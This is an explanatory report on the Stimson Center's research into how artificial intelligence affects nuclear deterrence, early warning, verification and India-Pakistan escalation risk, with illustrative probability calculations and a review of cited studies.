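# Stimson Center research on artificial intelligence and nuclear stability

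## The Stimson Center and the ways AI can affect nuclear stability

The Henry L. Stimson Center is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies international security. It has worked on nuclear weapons since its founding, and in recent years its researchers and outside writers it publishes have begun to study how artificial intelligence affects the risk of nuclear war. A computer launching missiles by itself is a smaller concern than AI's possible effects on what a warning system reports, how long a leader has to think, how much officers trust what they see on a screen, and whether a rival can find the weapons that are meant to survive an attack.

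### Stimson and its nuclear work

Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon founded the Stimson Center in 1989. Its earliest work often dealt with arms control and weapons of mass destruction, according to its own history. The Stimson Center says Blechman had been an assistant director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Carter, and Krepon had worked on US-Soviet nuclear arms control at the State Department from 1979 to 1981. They named the centre after Henry L. Stimson, the Secretary of War who oversaw the development and use of the atomic bomb and later resolved to work for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

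Krepon spent much of his career promoting confidence-building measures between India and Pakistan, such as hotlines and notifications, which lower the risk of one side misreading the other. *Stimson’s South Asia Programming to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* credits the centre's workshops and unofficial meetings with having "midwifed" every such measure the two governments have agreed to. This is the centre's own assessment, and both governments had their own reasons to sign. Blechman focused more on disarmament. From 2007 he directed a study of whether states could eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. According to the Stimson Center, the study's chief researcher built a computer game in which players tried to cheat on a disarmament agreement.

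Stimson took in $14.9 million in 2024 and spent $13.7 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Henry L Stimson Center*. Contributions made up 78% of the revenue and fees for programme services 21%. The contributions included $5.3 million in government grants, or 36% of revenue, up from $2.3 million the year before, according to *The Henry L Stimson Center*, a profile from the data service Impala. Some of that increase may be due to accounting, since Stimson records a multi-year commitment in the year the donor makes it, according to its *Funding & Finances* page. The Carnegie Corporation, a private donor, describes the centre as partly its own creation in *Henry L. Stimson Center* (2023).

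The Stimson Center spreads its work on AI and nuclear risk across several programmes. *Converging Technology and Global Security* describes a programme that studies AI, blockchain and nuclear technology together and tests shared digital ledgers for nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection that keep civilian material out of bombs. The South Asia Program runs fellowships, free courses and South Asian Voices, an online platform whose authors write in a personal capacity. Reimagining US Grand Strategy approaches nuclear weapons through American force posture. The Center's staff list also includes the Cyber Program, led by Allison Pytlak, and the Strategic Foresight Hub, led by Julian Mueller-Kaler, which work in the related fields of digital security and forecasting. The initiative described in *Nuclear Disruption* draws on directors from several programmes.

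### Deterrence and the two sides of stability

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat is credible only if some of the weapons behind it would survive, so deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, a report from Stimson's grand strategy programme, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that a survivable force able to inflict unacceptable retaliation is sufficient, and that anything beyond it signals offensive intent and invites countermeasures. They disagree with scholars such as Matthew Kroenig, who holds that a superior arsenal matters. They also acknowledge a challenge from Brendan Green and Austin Long, who think second-strike forces are more vulnerable than the sufficiency view assumes. AI bears directly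 on this dispute about vulnerability.

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Specialists divide it into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability depends on whether either side would do better by striking first in a confrontation, over hours or days. Arms-race stability depends on whether each side decides, over years, that it must build more weapons or different ones. A technology can upset one without the other. For example, a tracking system may be too unreliable to justify a first strike but still lead the other side to build more launchers.

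### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. In the United States it includes more than 200 programmes. They must meet two competing requirements, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work without that order.

The chain starts with early warning, which detects a possible missile attack. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine, and radars track the object. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present American equipment as semi-automated: software detects and tracks, and human operators judge whether the track is a threat. Command centres combine the feeds into one picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control,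 and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that the United States already uses "classic" AI, which follows rules written by people, to combine warning data. The country is probably also exploring machine learning, in which software learns from examples.

A credible warning goes to the president, who confers with advisers and chooses from a menu of options that planners have already prepared. Proposals for AI at this stage concern decision-support systems, which sort information or suggest options for a human who decides. These systems might help write war plans or predict how an adversary will behave. The president's order then goes to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, and AI could help verify identities and signals at this stage. Some analysts would go further and delegate nuclear decisions to automated systems. The Federation's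 workshop saw little danger in using AI for maintenance, training and logistics, which run alongside the whole chain.

Specialists disagree most about decision support, the middle of the chain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's earlier paper, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, rated AI decision support as relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, but judged automated retaliation and fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems highly risky. The Federation's participants placed decision support among the riskier uses. Specialists also disagree about the present situation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. He and the Federation may count different things as AI, though his article also quotes the head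 of US Strategic Command promising to use it to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Shanahan worries more about adjacent systems, such as intelligence tools and conventional sensors, whose output can reach nuclear decision-makers without anyone telling them that AI shaped it.

### False and missed warnings

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre outside Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction, though he was not certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also did not much trust the system, which was new, and no other source had confirmed the launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

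Machine learning has a similar weakness. Systems often perform worse when conditions differ from their training examples, and nobody has a dataset of real nuclear attacks to train them on. An adversary might also corrupt the training data. Software that has learned to reject false tracks may also make the opposite error and reject a genuine missile that looks unfamiliar.

AI can also help prevent false alarms, however. Agahi cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses machine learning to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect when a sensor starts producing odd readings. Detecting odd readings would be useful because technical failures have caused several past false alarms.

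A small calculation shows how much such improvements could matter, and what could undo them. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose the chance of attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, a sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days one would expect one attack, which the sensor almost certainly catches, and about ten false alarms. An alarm therefore has roughly one chance in eleven of being real:

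(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

If a second sensor's errors are independent of the first one's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days.

| What the officer has | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 9% |
| One alarm, after better software cuts false alarms to 1 day in 10,000 | about 50% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | about 99% |
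| Two alarms, where 1 in 10 false alarms appears on both feeds | about 49% |
| Two alarms, where one AI system makes the same error on both feeds | about 9% |

The bottom two rows show the worrying cases. If one AI system processes both feeds, a single flaw can set off both alarms, and their agreement adds little or no evidence for the officer. Even a modest overlap in errors lowers the 99% figure to about 50%. Shanahan warns of the same problem when he describes errors that spread across connected systems. Yet modernisers want to merge feeds. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology to combine satellite, radar and other data and find connections that analysts miss. Keeping the analyses separate also has drawbacks, because it takes longer and a rule that both sensors must agree would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

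The likelihood that an alarm signals a real attack depends as much on the starting estimate as on the sensor. If leaders in a tense week put the chance of attack that day at 1 in 100, the same single alarm raises it to about 91%. Petrov made this kind of judgment when he asked whether an attack with five missiles made sense, and Agahi doubts that AI has the political and military context to do so.

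### Less time to decide

Some nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means retaliating based on sensor data before any warhead has landed. Shanahan points out that this can leave leaders only minutes to decide, while other crises allow days or weeks. AI is attractive because software that sorts the data in seconds would leave the president more of those minutes.

Some participants in the Federation's workshop welcomed that prospect. Others expected the reverse, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions and speeds up the whole conflict. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that this can happen even if the nuclear forces use no AI. If one army's targeting software halves the time between spotting a missile base and striking it, the other side has half as long to act before it loses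 the base, so it shortens its own procedures, perhaps by dropping a second check. If the base houses dual-capable systems, which can serve conventional or nuclear missions, its owner may also interpret a conventional strike as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

So it matters who gets the minutes that AI saves. According to the Federation's report, the benefit has not been tested against other ways of gaining time, including changes of doctrine. One large change would be to give up launching on warning. A state confident that its forces can survive an attack does not need to launch on warning, and its leaders could wait for the evidence.

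### Trust in the machine

Petrov's suspicion of his equipment served him well. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. Participants at the Federation's workshop discussed research in which people followed machine instructions despite visible reasons not to, and they feared that staff would lose skills as they came to rely on software.

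During an alert, the system might display a confident assessment to an officer who has two minutes to respond, cannot see how the software reached its answer, and remembers that it was always right in exercises. With no time to look for a reason to object, the officer would pass the assessment up the chain as their own. The leader at the top would then believe that a person and a machine had separately reached the same view, although the officer would no longer be an independent sensor in the calculation above.

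Keeping a human in the loop means that the system cannot act until a person has decided. This requirement is central to government pledges on human control and rules out automatic launch, but it does not make the person's judgment independent. SIPRI adds that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting. People can also err by ignoring sound analysis because a computer produced it. Some participants in the Federation's workshop hoped that AI would correct human prejudices by presenting a more balanced set of facts. That hope is reasonable but has little evidence behind it, and the participants agreed that psychologists need to do more work on how people react to AI analysis.

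### Finding hidden submarines and launchers

Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive because an enemy cannot find them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies a possible danger to these mobile nuclear forces from the combination of growing numbers of sensors, AI that can sift the data they collect, and accurate conventional weapons that could then hit the targets. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write that in a crisis, a threat to a country's ability to retaliate may create incentives for preemption. A government that expects to lose its missiles soon has a reason to fire them first, and outside a crisis it has a reason to build more.

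Disarming a nuclear power would be extraordinarily hard. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning and, at the same time, find and destroy every submarine and mobile launcher within minutes. One surviving submarine could be enough to defeat the plan. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects new undersea technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, because geography makes it hard to follow one for long.

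That is good evidence for quiet fleets, but Sanchez's reassurance covers submarines that are survivable now, and the Federation's participants described China's as noisier and easier to find. They also thought that American AI for detecting objects in images could endanger China's mobile launchers on land, and some guessed that worry about survivability was one reason China's arsenal has grown. If so, arms-race stability has already suffered. China might also use AI to protect its launchers, by predicting and tracking the American systems that search for them and moving the launchers to avoid detection.

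Fear of a rival's AI can destabilise nuclear relations even before the technology works. Shanahan thinks the perception that a rival is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be enough, and the Federation's participants expected states to assume the worst about each other. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that invite escalation at machine speed, and vice versa. A government that doubts its launchers will survive has strong reasons to launch on warning, to automate the warning, and to accept a single picture fused from different sources because it arrives sooner.

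## Stimson's work from military AI to nuclear verification, 2019 to 2026

In August 2019 the Stimson Center held a two-day workshop on military AI at UN headquarters in New York with the UN's disarmament office and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation. The workshop papers cover AI in war generally, but they describe most of the nuclear dangers that Stimson's writers took up again in 2025. The later work focuses less on nuclear forces and more on verification, which means using inspections, sensors or data to check that a state keeps its nuclear commitments.

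### The 2019 papers on military AI

The papers make up *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publication. Melanie Sisson, a nonresident fellow at Stimson, summarised the discussion, and outside specialists wrote the rest, including most of the nuclear argument. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote an introduction on nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security gave an American view, Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center a Russian one, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association a Chinese one.

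Sisson mentioned nuclear weapons in one sentence, which said participants had debated whether an attacker could use AI to corrupt command systems, including nuclear early warning. Participants also noted that connecting several AI systems could make a malfunction harder to find, and they worried that competition would push armies to deploy poorly tested tools and hide what they were doing. They proposed modest measures: shared test protocols, openness between governments about new AI capabilities, a common vocabulary, and places for private companies on the committees that review new weapons. Some doubted that existing international law was sufficient, and most expected that several kinds of regulation would be necessary.

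Spindel described three dangers to nuclear deterrence. AI might make a counterforce strike, an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons, look feasible. A state that feared such a strike, or feared interference with its command system, might use its weapons before it lost them. Accidents would become more likely as governments moved AI higher up the chain of nuclear decisions. Building on Kozyulin's point that some countries cannot afford to compete in AI, she added that such a country could respond cheaply by putting its forces on higher alert and giving commanders advance authority to launch. That might strengthen deterrence for a while, but it would raise the risk of a launch by mistake.

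Scharre was concerned about machines that work exactly as intended. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders decided that they would attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets did, the leaders changed their minds. An automated system with the original instruction would have attacked. Scharre argued that people predict their own future choices badly, so an order that seems sensible beforehand can be wrong by the time a machine carries it out. He compared fast military systems to stock-trading algorithms, which in May 2010 helped cause the American market to fall nearly 10% within minutes. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too quickly. Armies at war have no outside authority to impose such a halt, so they would have to build in their own limits.

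Kozyulin discussed nuclear forces in the most depth. He expected fleets of unmanned vessels to make the oceans more transparent, and he thought AI-guided precision weapons might destroy command centres without high-yield warheads. He reported that the Russian military was reluctant to give AI much of a role, and cited a Russian military scientist who would limit it to preparing information for a commander. Despite this reluctance, he thought that as warning times shrink, a series of technical upgrades could hand threat assessment to a machine without any political or military leader having decided to do so.

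In her introduction, Spindel reported that the authors agreed that AI should probably not make launch decisions and that it held promise for early warning. The papers only partly support this. The Chinese paper mentions nuclear weapons only in comparisons with other technologies. Scharre wrote that accurate warning of a surprise attack would be stabilising, but that AI probably could not provide it because too few such attacks have happened for anyone to know what precedes them.

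Some of the technical discussion is also out of date. Scharre described AI systems as unable to adapt to new tasks on their own, which is much less true of today's models, though his objection about data still holds.

### From reactor security to verification

Stimson's earlier work on cyber risk dealt with civil nuclear plants. One brief for plant operators warned that attackers could use AI to write more convincing fraudulent messages or scan for unpatched software, and that fake video could disrupt the response to a reactor accident. It also warned that disconnecting a system from the internet does not make it secure. The brief recommended that operators, emergency services and officials agree on trusted channels beforehand and rehearse using them. It did not discuss weapons, but rival governments need a trusted channel, such as a hotline, for the same reason.

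Cindy Vestergaard brought these concerns into Stimson's writing on nuclear weapons. She leads its programme on converging technologies, and from 2016 to 2022 she directed its work on nuclear safeguards. The Canadian government commissioned her memo with Richard Cupitt and others, *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025), for a meeting of experts during Canada's G7 presidency. It surveys AI, synthetic biology, quantum technology and 3D printing in relation to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Her shorter essay *Verify, Verify, Verify*, which Stimson published eighty years after Hiroshima, applies the same ideas to nuclear risk. Her main claim is that inspectors must now check the data, sensors and software they use to learn about uranium and warheads, as well as the uranium and warheads themselves.

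Both texts move quickly between technologies, and it is easy to credit AI with effects that Vestergaard attributes to something else.

| Technology | Danger she describes | Possible use in verification |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Convincing fakes, falsified safeguards data, errors that are hard to trace | Finding anomalies in large sets of data |
| Quantum sensors | Exposing submarines and missile launchers | Detecting secret activity, confirming dismantlement |
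| Quantum computers | Breaking the encryption that protects command systems | Modelling the signatures of weapons |
| 3D printing | Sensitive parts that escape export controls | Digital production records, custom tools for inspectors |

### Fakes, opaque systems and the 3% figure

Vestergaard starts with synthetic media. Language models and deepfakes make it cheap to produce false text, sound and video, and she expects them to increase the speed and scale of nuclear disinformation. Her memo supports this with a fraud statistic, that attacks involving deepfakes rose by 3,000% in 2023. The same passage reports that about 80% of fraud attacks that year were unsophisticated. These figures describe criminals deceiving identity checks, and a 3,000% rise can start from a very small number. They are evidence that the tools are spreading, but not that a fake could pass through a military warning system,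 which relies on satellites and radars. A fake is more likely to affect a nuclear crisis indirectly, by angering the public or misleading a leader about what the other side has said.

Her second concern is that AI systems are opaque, which makes it hard to trace how they influenced a result. Someone who wanted to hide a diversion of nuclear material could tamper with safeguards data or with the examples used to train an inspector's software. As a partial remedy, the memo proposes the shared digital ledgers that Stimson has been testing, which record who entered or changed each piece of data. Inspectors would still need seals, cameras and visits, because a ledger can reveal that someone altered a reading after it was entered but not that the reading was false from the start.

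Vestergaard thinks the opacity matters more because less than 3% of AI research concerns safety. The Stimson Center essay gives no source for this figure, and the memo's footnote leads to an introductory explainer on IBM's website rather than a study that counted research. Any such count depends on whether "safety" includes work on bias, reliability or security, which can overlap with ordinary engineering. A count of published research would also miss much of the testing that armies do on their own systems, because it is secret. The figure is a reasonable rough sign that safety receives a small share of attention, but we can learn very little from it about the safety of nuclear command systems.

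Vestergaard writes very little about command systems in the essay and the memo. In the essay, she worries that regulators have hardly discussed where human intervention matters most, and gives nuclear command and control as one example, along with reactor control rooms and emergency alerts. In the memo, she writes that opaque AI in nuclear weapons systems could lower the threshold for decisions and make escalation more likely, but she cites no evidence for this and does not explain how it would happen.

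The memo's best evidence on AI and weapons concerns chemical weapons. Researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model, and in under six hours it identified 40,000 toxic molecules, including nerve agents. There is no close nuclear equivalent, because a weapon design is useless without uranium or plutonium. According to the memo, "agentic AI", meaning systems that set and pursue goals, might also be a decade away. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though people still usually set the goals. Any safeguards plan based on ten years of warning needs revising.

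3D printing worries Vestergaard because a digital design file can cross a border without passing through customs. In 2017 engineers at a Slovenian reactor installed a pump part they had printed without the original drawings. A pump part is much easier to make than a component for enriching uranium, however, and according to the memo, finishing a printed object takes considerable skill and more than half the production time. AI could help with the design, but the export control problem would exist without it.

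### Drones and exposed nuclear forces

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with cheap drones in Operation Spider's Web. Vestergaard describes the attack as a strategic blow to Russia's cruise missile fleet, though more precisely the drones hit aircraft, including bombers that can launch cruise missiles. Some of these bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so a conventional attack by a non-nuclear country damaged part of Russia's nuclear force. The attack is the strongest evidence in the essay because it is a real event.

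The Spider's Web attack hit bombers parked in the open, which are among the easiest nuclear forces to hit, and left Russia's submarines and buried missiles untouched. It therefore does not show that drones can disarm a nuclear power. AI was not clearly decisive either, since the operation depended heavily on cheap equipment and on getting the drones close to their targets. Vestergaard also says that drones could carry nuclear weapons. The small drones used in Spider's Web could not have lifted any known warhead, but a large unmanned aircraft could. In 2019, Scharre had warned that a state might lose control of such an aircraft or accidentally signal escalation with it.

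Her claim that matters most for strategic stability is that quantum sensors will erode second-strike capability by finding submarines and missile launchers. She gives no range, date or test result, and Sanchez's review of submarine detection offers little support for the claim.

Physical limits are another reason for caution. A quantum magnetometer can detect a submarine because the steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Far from the hull, this disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so detecting the same hull from ten times as far away requires a sensor about 1,000 times more sensitive. The extra sensitivity is useless if natural magnetic noise masks the signal. AI could help separate the signal from the noise, which is probably its main contribution here.

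Even good sensors would leave gaps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker had a 90% chance of locating each of eight submarines at a given moment and that the chances were independent. It would locate all eight only 43% of the time:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

If a single breakthrough exposed every submarine, the assumption of independence would no longer hold, and the attacker's odds would be much better. Vestergaard's claim depends on such a breakthrough, but she does not identify one. Land-based mobile launchers are a more plausible target, although Spindel noted in 2019 that few public photographs of them exist for training software. Military intelligence agencies presumably have many more.

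New technology can also help the side that is hiding its forces. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) said that commercial innovation could make nuclear forces more vulnerable but could also make deterrence more resilient. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Vestergaard's, that forces already exposed may become more so while quiet submarines will probably stay hidden.

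### AI as a tool for inspectors

Vestergaard is more persuasive about AI as an aid to inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, collects far more surveillance data than its staff can easily review. She reports that the agency increasingly uses AI to analyse this data. It is still working out its internal policies and guidelines for AI. According to the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, these will draw on the conclusions of workshop participants, who stressed responsible use and collaboration with outside experts.

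Vestergaard mentions inspection and early warning together because AI can look for unusual patterns in both, but the consequences of an error are very different. If software flags an innocent movement at a storage site, an inspector can review the recording, ask the operator or visit, whereas an officer facing a missile alarm may have only minutes. In inspection, missed detections are a greater danger than false alarms. AI may help people hide something as much as it helps inspectors find it, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more.

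Stimson's recent work deals mostly with using AI to verify nuclear commitments. In 2019, Scharre discussed the separate problem of verifying commitments about AI itself. He was not optimistic, because inspectors can count ships and missiles but can't see software in the same way. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches would be hard to verify for the same reason.

In January 2026 Vestergaard followed the essay with a policy memo, *Harnessing AI to Move from Threat to Threat Reduction*, listed on her Stimson Center page. Its title suggests a further shift towards treating AI as a remedy.

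### AI at the Security Council

The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* recounts the Security Council's debate on AI of 24 September 2025, where South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, recalled that the UN's founders had faced the new threat of nuclear weapons. In a separate essay, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Allison Pytlak warns that the Council's future viability is in question if it keeps overlooking new technologies. She discusses a four-country statement on AI that asks UN members to work together to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks". Pytlak sees some value in this cautious approach because it keeps countries talking without forcing early decisions on disputed issues, but she is unsure whether it can keep up with the technology.

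The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* reports that the Council continued its discussions with an informal dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026. Pytlak covers the Council's whole mandate, including conflict and peace operations, so nuclear weapons are only one possible application. They are an especially difficult one for the Council because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and a veto, and any of them could block a binding rule on its own command system.

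### Nuclear superiority and arms racing

Stimson's main recent argument about arms racing is Preble and Ruiz's case against seeking nuclear superiority, which rests on the nature of nuclear crises and the record of nuclear threats, not on AI. An earlier Stimson commentary set out Kroenig's opposing argument that a stronger force reduces the harm a state can expect from a nuclear war, which increases its resolve and gives it leverage.

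A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose a leader gains something worth 1 by standing firm, gets nothing by backing down, and loses C if nuclear war follows. Standing firm is worthwhile when the chance of war is below

1 ÷ (1 + C)

If a war would do 1,000 times as much harm as losing the dispute, the leader can accept about a 0.1% risk of war. A superior arsenal that halved the harm would raise this to about 0.2%. Kroenig could reply that the leader would then run twice the risk, which is an advantage in a contest of nerve. But this advantage only helps if leaders can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% risk, and they probably can't if Preble and Ruiz are right that nuclear crises are "intensely personal, uncertain, and contextual".

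AI would matter to this dispute if it could greatly reduce the enemy's retaliation. Halving the damage would change little, because the remaining loss would still be unbearable. But if one side could find and destroy nearly all of the other's nuclear forces, C would fall sharply and superiority would become valuable. The AI Frontiers warning about a gap in AI capabilities rests on this possibility. Preble and Ruiz's argument therefore holds as long as second-strike forces survive, so it depends on the evidence about whether sensors can find them.

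In a later article, *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*, Preble and Ruiz call a survivable retaliatory force a means to a temporary end and see arms control as the only prospect of a lasting settlement. Any arms control agreement of this kind would need inspectors, so Vestergaard's work on verification has a practical importance that neither programme spells out.

### Nuclear Disruption and the gap on command systems

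Stimson now groups much of this work under its Nuclear Disruption initiative, which lists ten experts. The initiative has three themes: regional crises; competition between major powers and the spread of weapons; and technology and energy. Its aims include finding new ways to manage crises, helping governments improve their nuclear laws and security, and publishing work by outside specialists. Under technology and energy, the centre names AI and says it is changing everything from reactor design to verification and "decision-making". The description of crises refers only to "emerging technologies", although a faulty warning would do the most harm during a crisis.

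The recent titles on the Stimson Center's *AI Security* page and its companion page on nuclear risks include no study devoted to AI in NC3. Five of the twelve titles on the AI page concern Korea, and others deal with online scams, employment and American democracy. Stimson's treatment of NC3 is brief and scattered across a sentence in Sisson's summary, Spindel's introduction and the other outside papers of 2019, and the short passages by Vestergaard.

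Other organisations have examined the subject directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists automation bias, invented outputs, software vulnerabilities and the erosion of second-strike capability as hazards for the Pentagon to manage. Scharre, who raised the question in 2019, returns to it with Depp in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), which revisits their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. On Stimson's own platforms, contributors to South Asian Voices look more closely than others at how AI could speed up a nuclear crisis.

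## AI and escalation between India and Pakistan since May 2025

The Stimson Center's South Asia Program considers South Asia the region where a nuclear exchange is most likely. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, still dispute Kashmir, and lie so close together that leaders would have only minutes to assess and act on a warning. According to the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, India has declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan pursues "full-spectrum deterrence", which aims to deter threats at every level of conflict. Pakistan might therefore consider nuclear use in a war that India still regarded as conventional.

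The programme's platform, South Asian Voices, publishes most of Stimson's discussion of AI in an India-Pakistan crisis. Some contributors join through a visiting fellowship that began in 1993, according to Stimson's *Visiting Fellow Research Roundtable*. The 2023 fellows studied security issues in India and Pakistan for a year and spent the summer in Washington, where they attended nearly 40 meetings with officials, academics and others.

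### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May launched Operation Sindoor, beginning with missile strikes on nine sites it described as militant infrastructure. *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) describes an 88-hour war of air battles, drone duels, naval manoeuvres and disinformation. The fighting intensified sharply late on 9 May. The United States and others feared rapid escalation and pressed for a ceasefire, which came on 10 May.

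Ahuja and White (2025), in *The India-Pakistan Crisis Reveals Shifting Geopolitical Realities*, describe the May 2025 conflict as the most serious fighting between the two countries in more than 50 years. It also included the first deep strikes across the international border since both openly became nuclear powers (Pervaiz, *One Year After Pahalgam*).

### The claims about AI targeting

Most claims about AI in the conflict trace back to Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who directed the Indian army's information systems during the operation. He told reporters in October 2025 that software had combined a live feed with 26 years of data on Pakistani forces. ThePrint quotes him as saying this achieved "94 percent accuracy". In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he gives a figure of over 90% for an application that tracks Pakistani sensors, their radio frequencies and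 the units that hold them. He also said that humans stayed in the loop throughout.

Neither account defines accuracy. It could mean how often the software located an object correctly, how often it identified the object correctly, or how often a weapon hit it. The headline of The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor* suggests the last meaning, but the article says the system provided information on army movements that helped targeting.

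Independent evidence confirms the damage but not the role of AI. A Washington Post analysis, which quoted the South Asia specialist Walter Ladwig, found damage at six Pakistani airfields, but these are fixed sites that India would have known about without AI. Software of the kind Sahni described would matter most for guns and missile units that change position, and no outside study has compared its output with their actual positions.

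Other accounts go further than Sahni did. The Jerusalem Post (2026) suggests that many would see the May 2025 fighting as the first large South Asian conflict in which AI had a central and openly declared role on both sides, but Pakistan has published few details of any operational use. India says that Akashteer, an air-defence network it calls fully automated, stopped incoming Pakistani drones and missiles, though this is again a government's description of its own equipment. The public record supports the more modest conclusion that the Indian army used AI to sort intelligence and help find targets.

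### How AI could shorten a crisis

In January 2026 South Asian Voices published *Next Generation Air Warfare in South Asia*, which sets out how escalation is supposed to proceed. A government detects the triggering event, verifies what happened and establishes who was responsible. Its political leaders then deliberate, and its forces carry out the response. The author fears that AI will let states bypass these stages almost entirely, as software finds a threat, matches it to a weapon and recommends an attack before anyone has considered whether an attack is wise.

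The second argument concerns connected systems. Militaries used to keep battlefield surveillance separate from the surveillance that supports nuclear deterrence. If one satellite network now serves both, jamming it to protect a few aircraft could look like an attempt to blind the other side's nuclear forces. A single false alarm could then set off retaliation "at machine speed".

The events of 2025 only partly fit this account. Fifteen days passed between the Pahalgam attack and India's first strikes, so AI did not rush the decision to strike. The author concedes that governments have rarely followed the orderly sequence, and adds that India allegedly struck without confirming who the attackers were. If so, the government skipped attribution for political reasons. AI is more likely to save time once fighting has started, when commanders must decide within minutes whether a radar track is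 a drone, an aircraft or a missile.

Much of the article's evidence consists of purchases and plans. For India, these include new radars for Su-30 fighters, a future stealth aircraft and 52 surveillance satellites, and for Pakistan, 40 Chinese J-35 fighters and an air force AI centre. They show that both militaries want faster and better-connected forces, but many of the items would matter just as much without AI. The article is also less critical of Pakistan, contrasting India's "relentless attempts" with Pakistan's "balancing game".

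The author wants the existing hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations to become a secure, 24-hour voice and data link that also connects to air force operations rooms. Each side would share its raw radio-spectrum logs within 12 hours of suspected jamming or spoofing. The hotline could help during a fast exchange, but the logs would arrive too late for decisions made in minutes, and both militaries would hesitate to share them because they reveal what their sensors can detect.

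### Wrong targets and weak checks

An April 2026 article in South Asian Voices deals more directly with targeting. Its main concern is dual-capable systems. Rocket, artillery and missile units can look alike in sensor data, so software might label a nuclear-capable launcher as ordinary artillery. Pakistan could then interpret a strike on it as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. Old data makes this mistake more likely, because a unit that appears in a 26-year archive may have moved or changed its equipment.

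The danger grows with the number of targets. Suppose that 94% accuracy means that the software labels 94 of every 100 targets correctly and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong label among *n* targets is then

1 − 0.94ⁿ

This is about 43% for nine targets and about 95% for fifty. Most such errors would not involve nuclear weapons, though they could still kill civilians.

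According to the April article, the United States struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of its 2026 war with Iran, while the campaign against the Islamic State took about six months to strike as many. The two wars differed in their aims, forces and kind of enemy, so the author overstates AI's contribution by treating this 45-fold difference as a measure of it. Still, a military that struck 500 targets a day with a 6% error rate would hit 30 wrong ones daily.

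Human review should catch these errors, but haste, automation bias and fading skills can weaken it. The paper cites reports that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to check each target from an AI system called Lavender.

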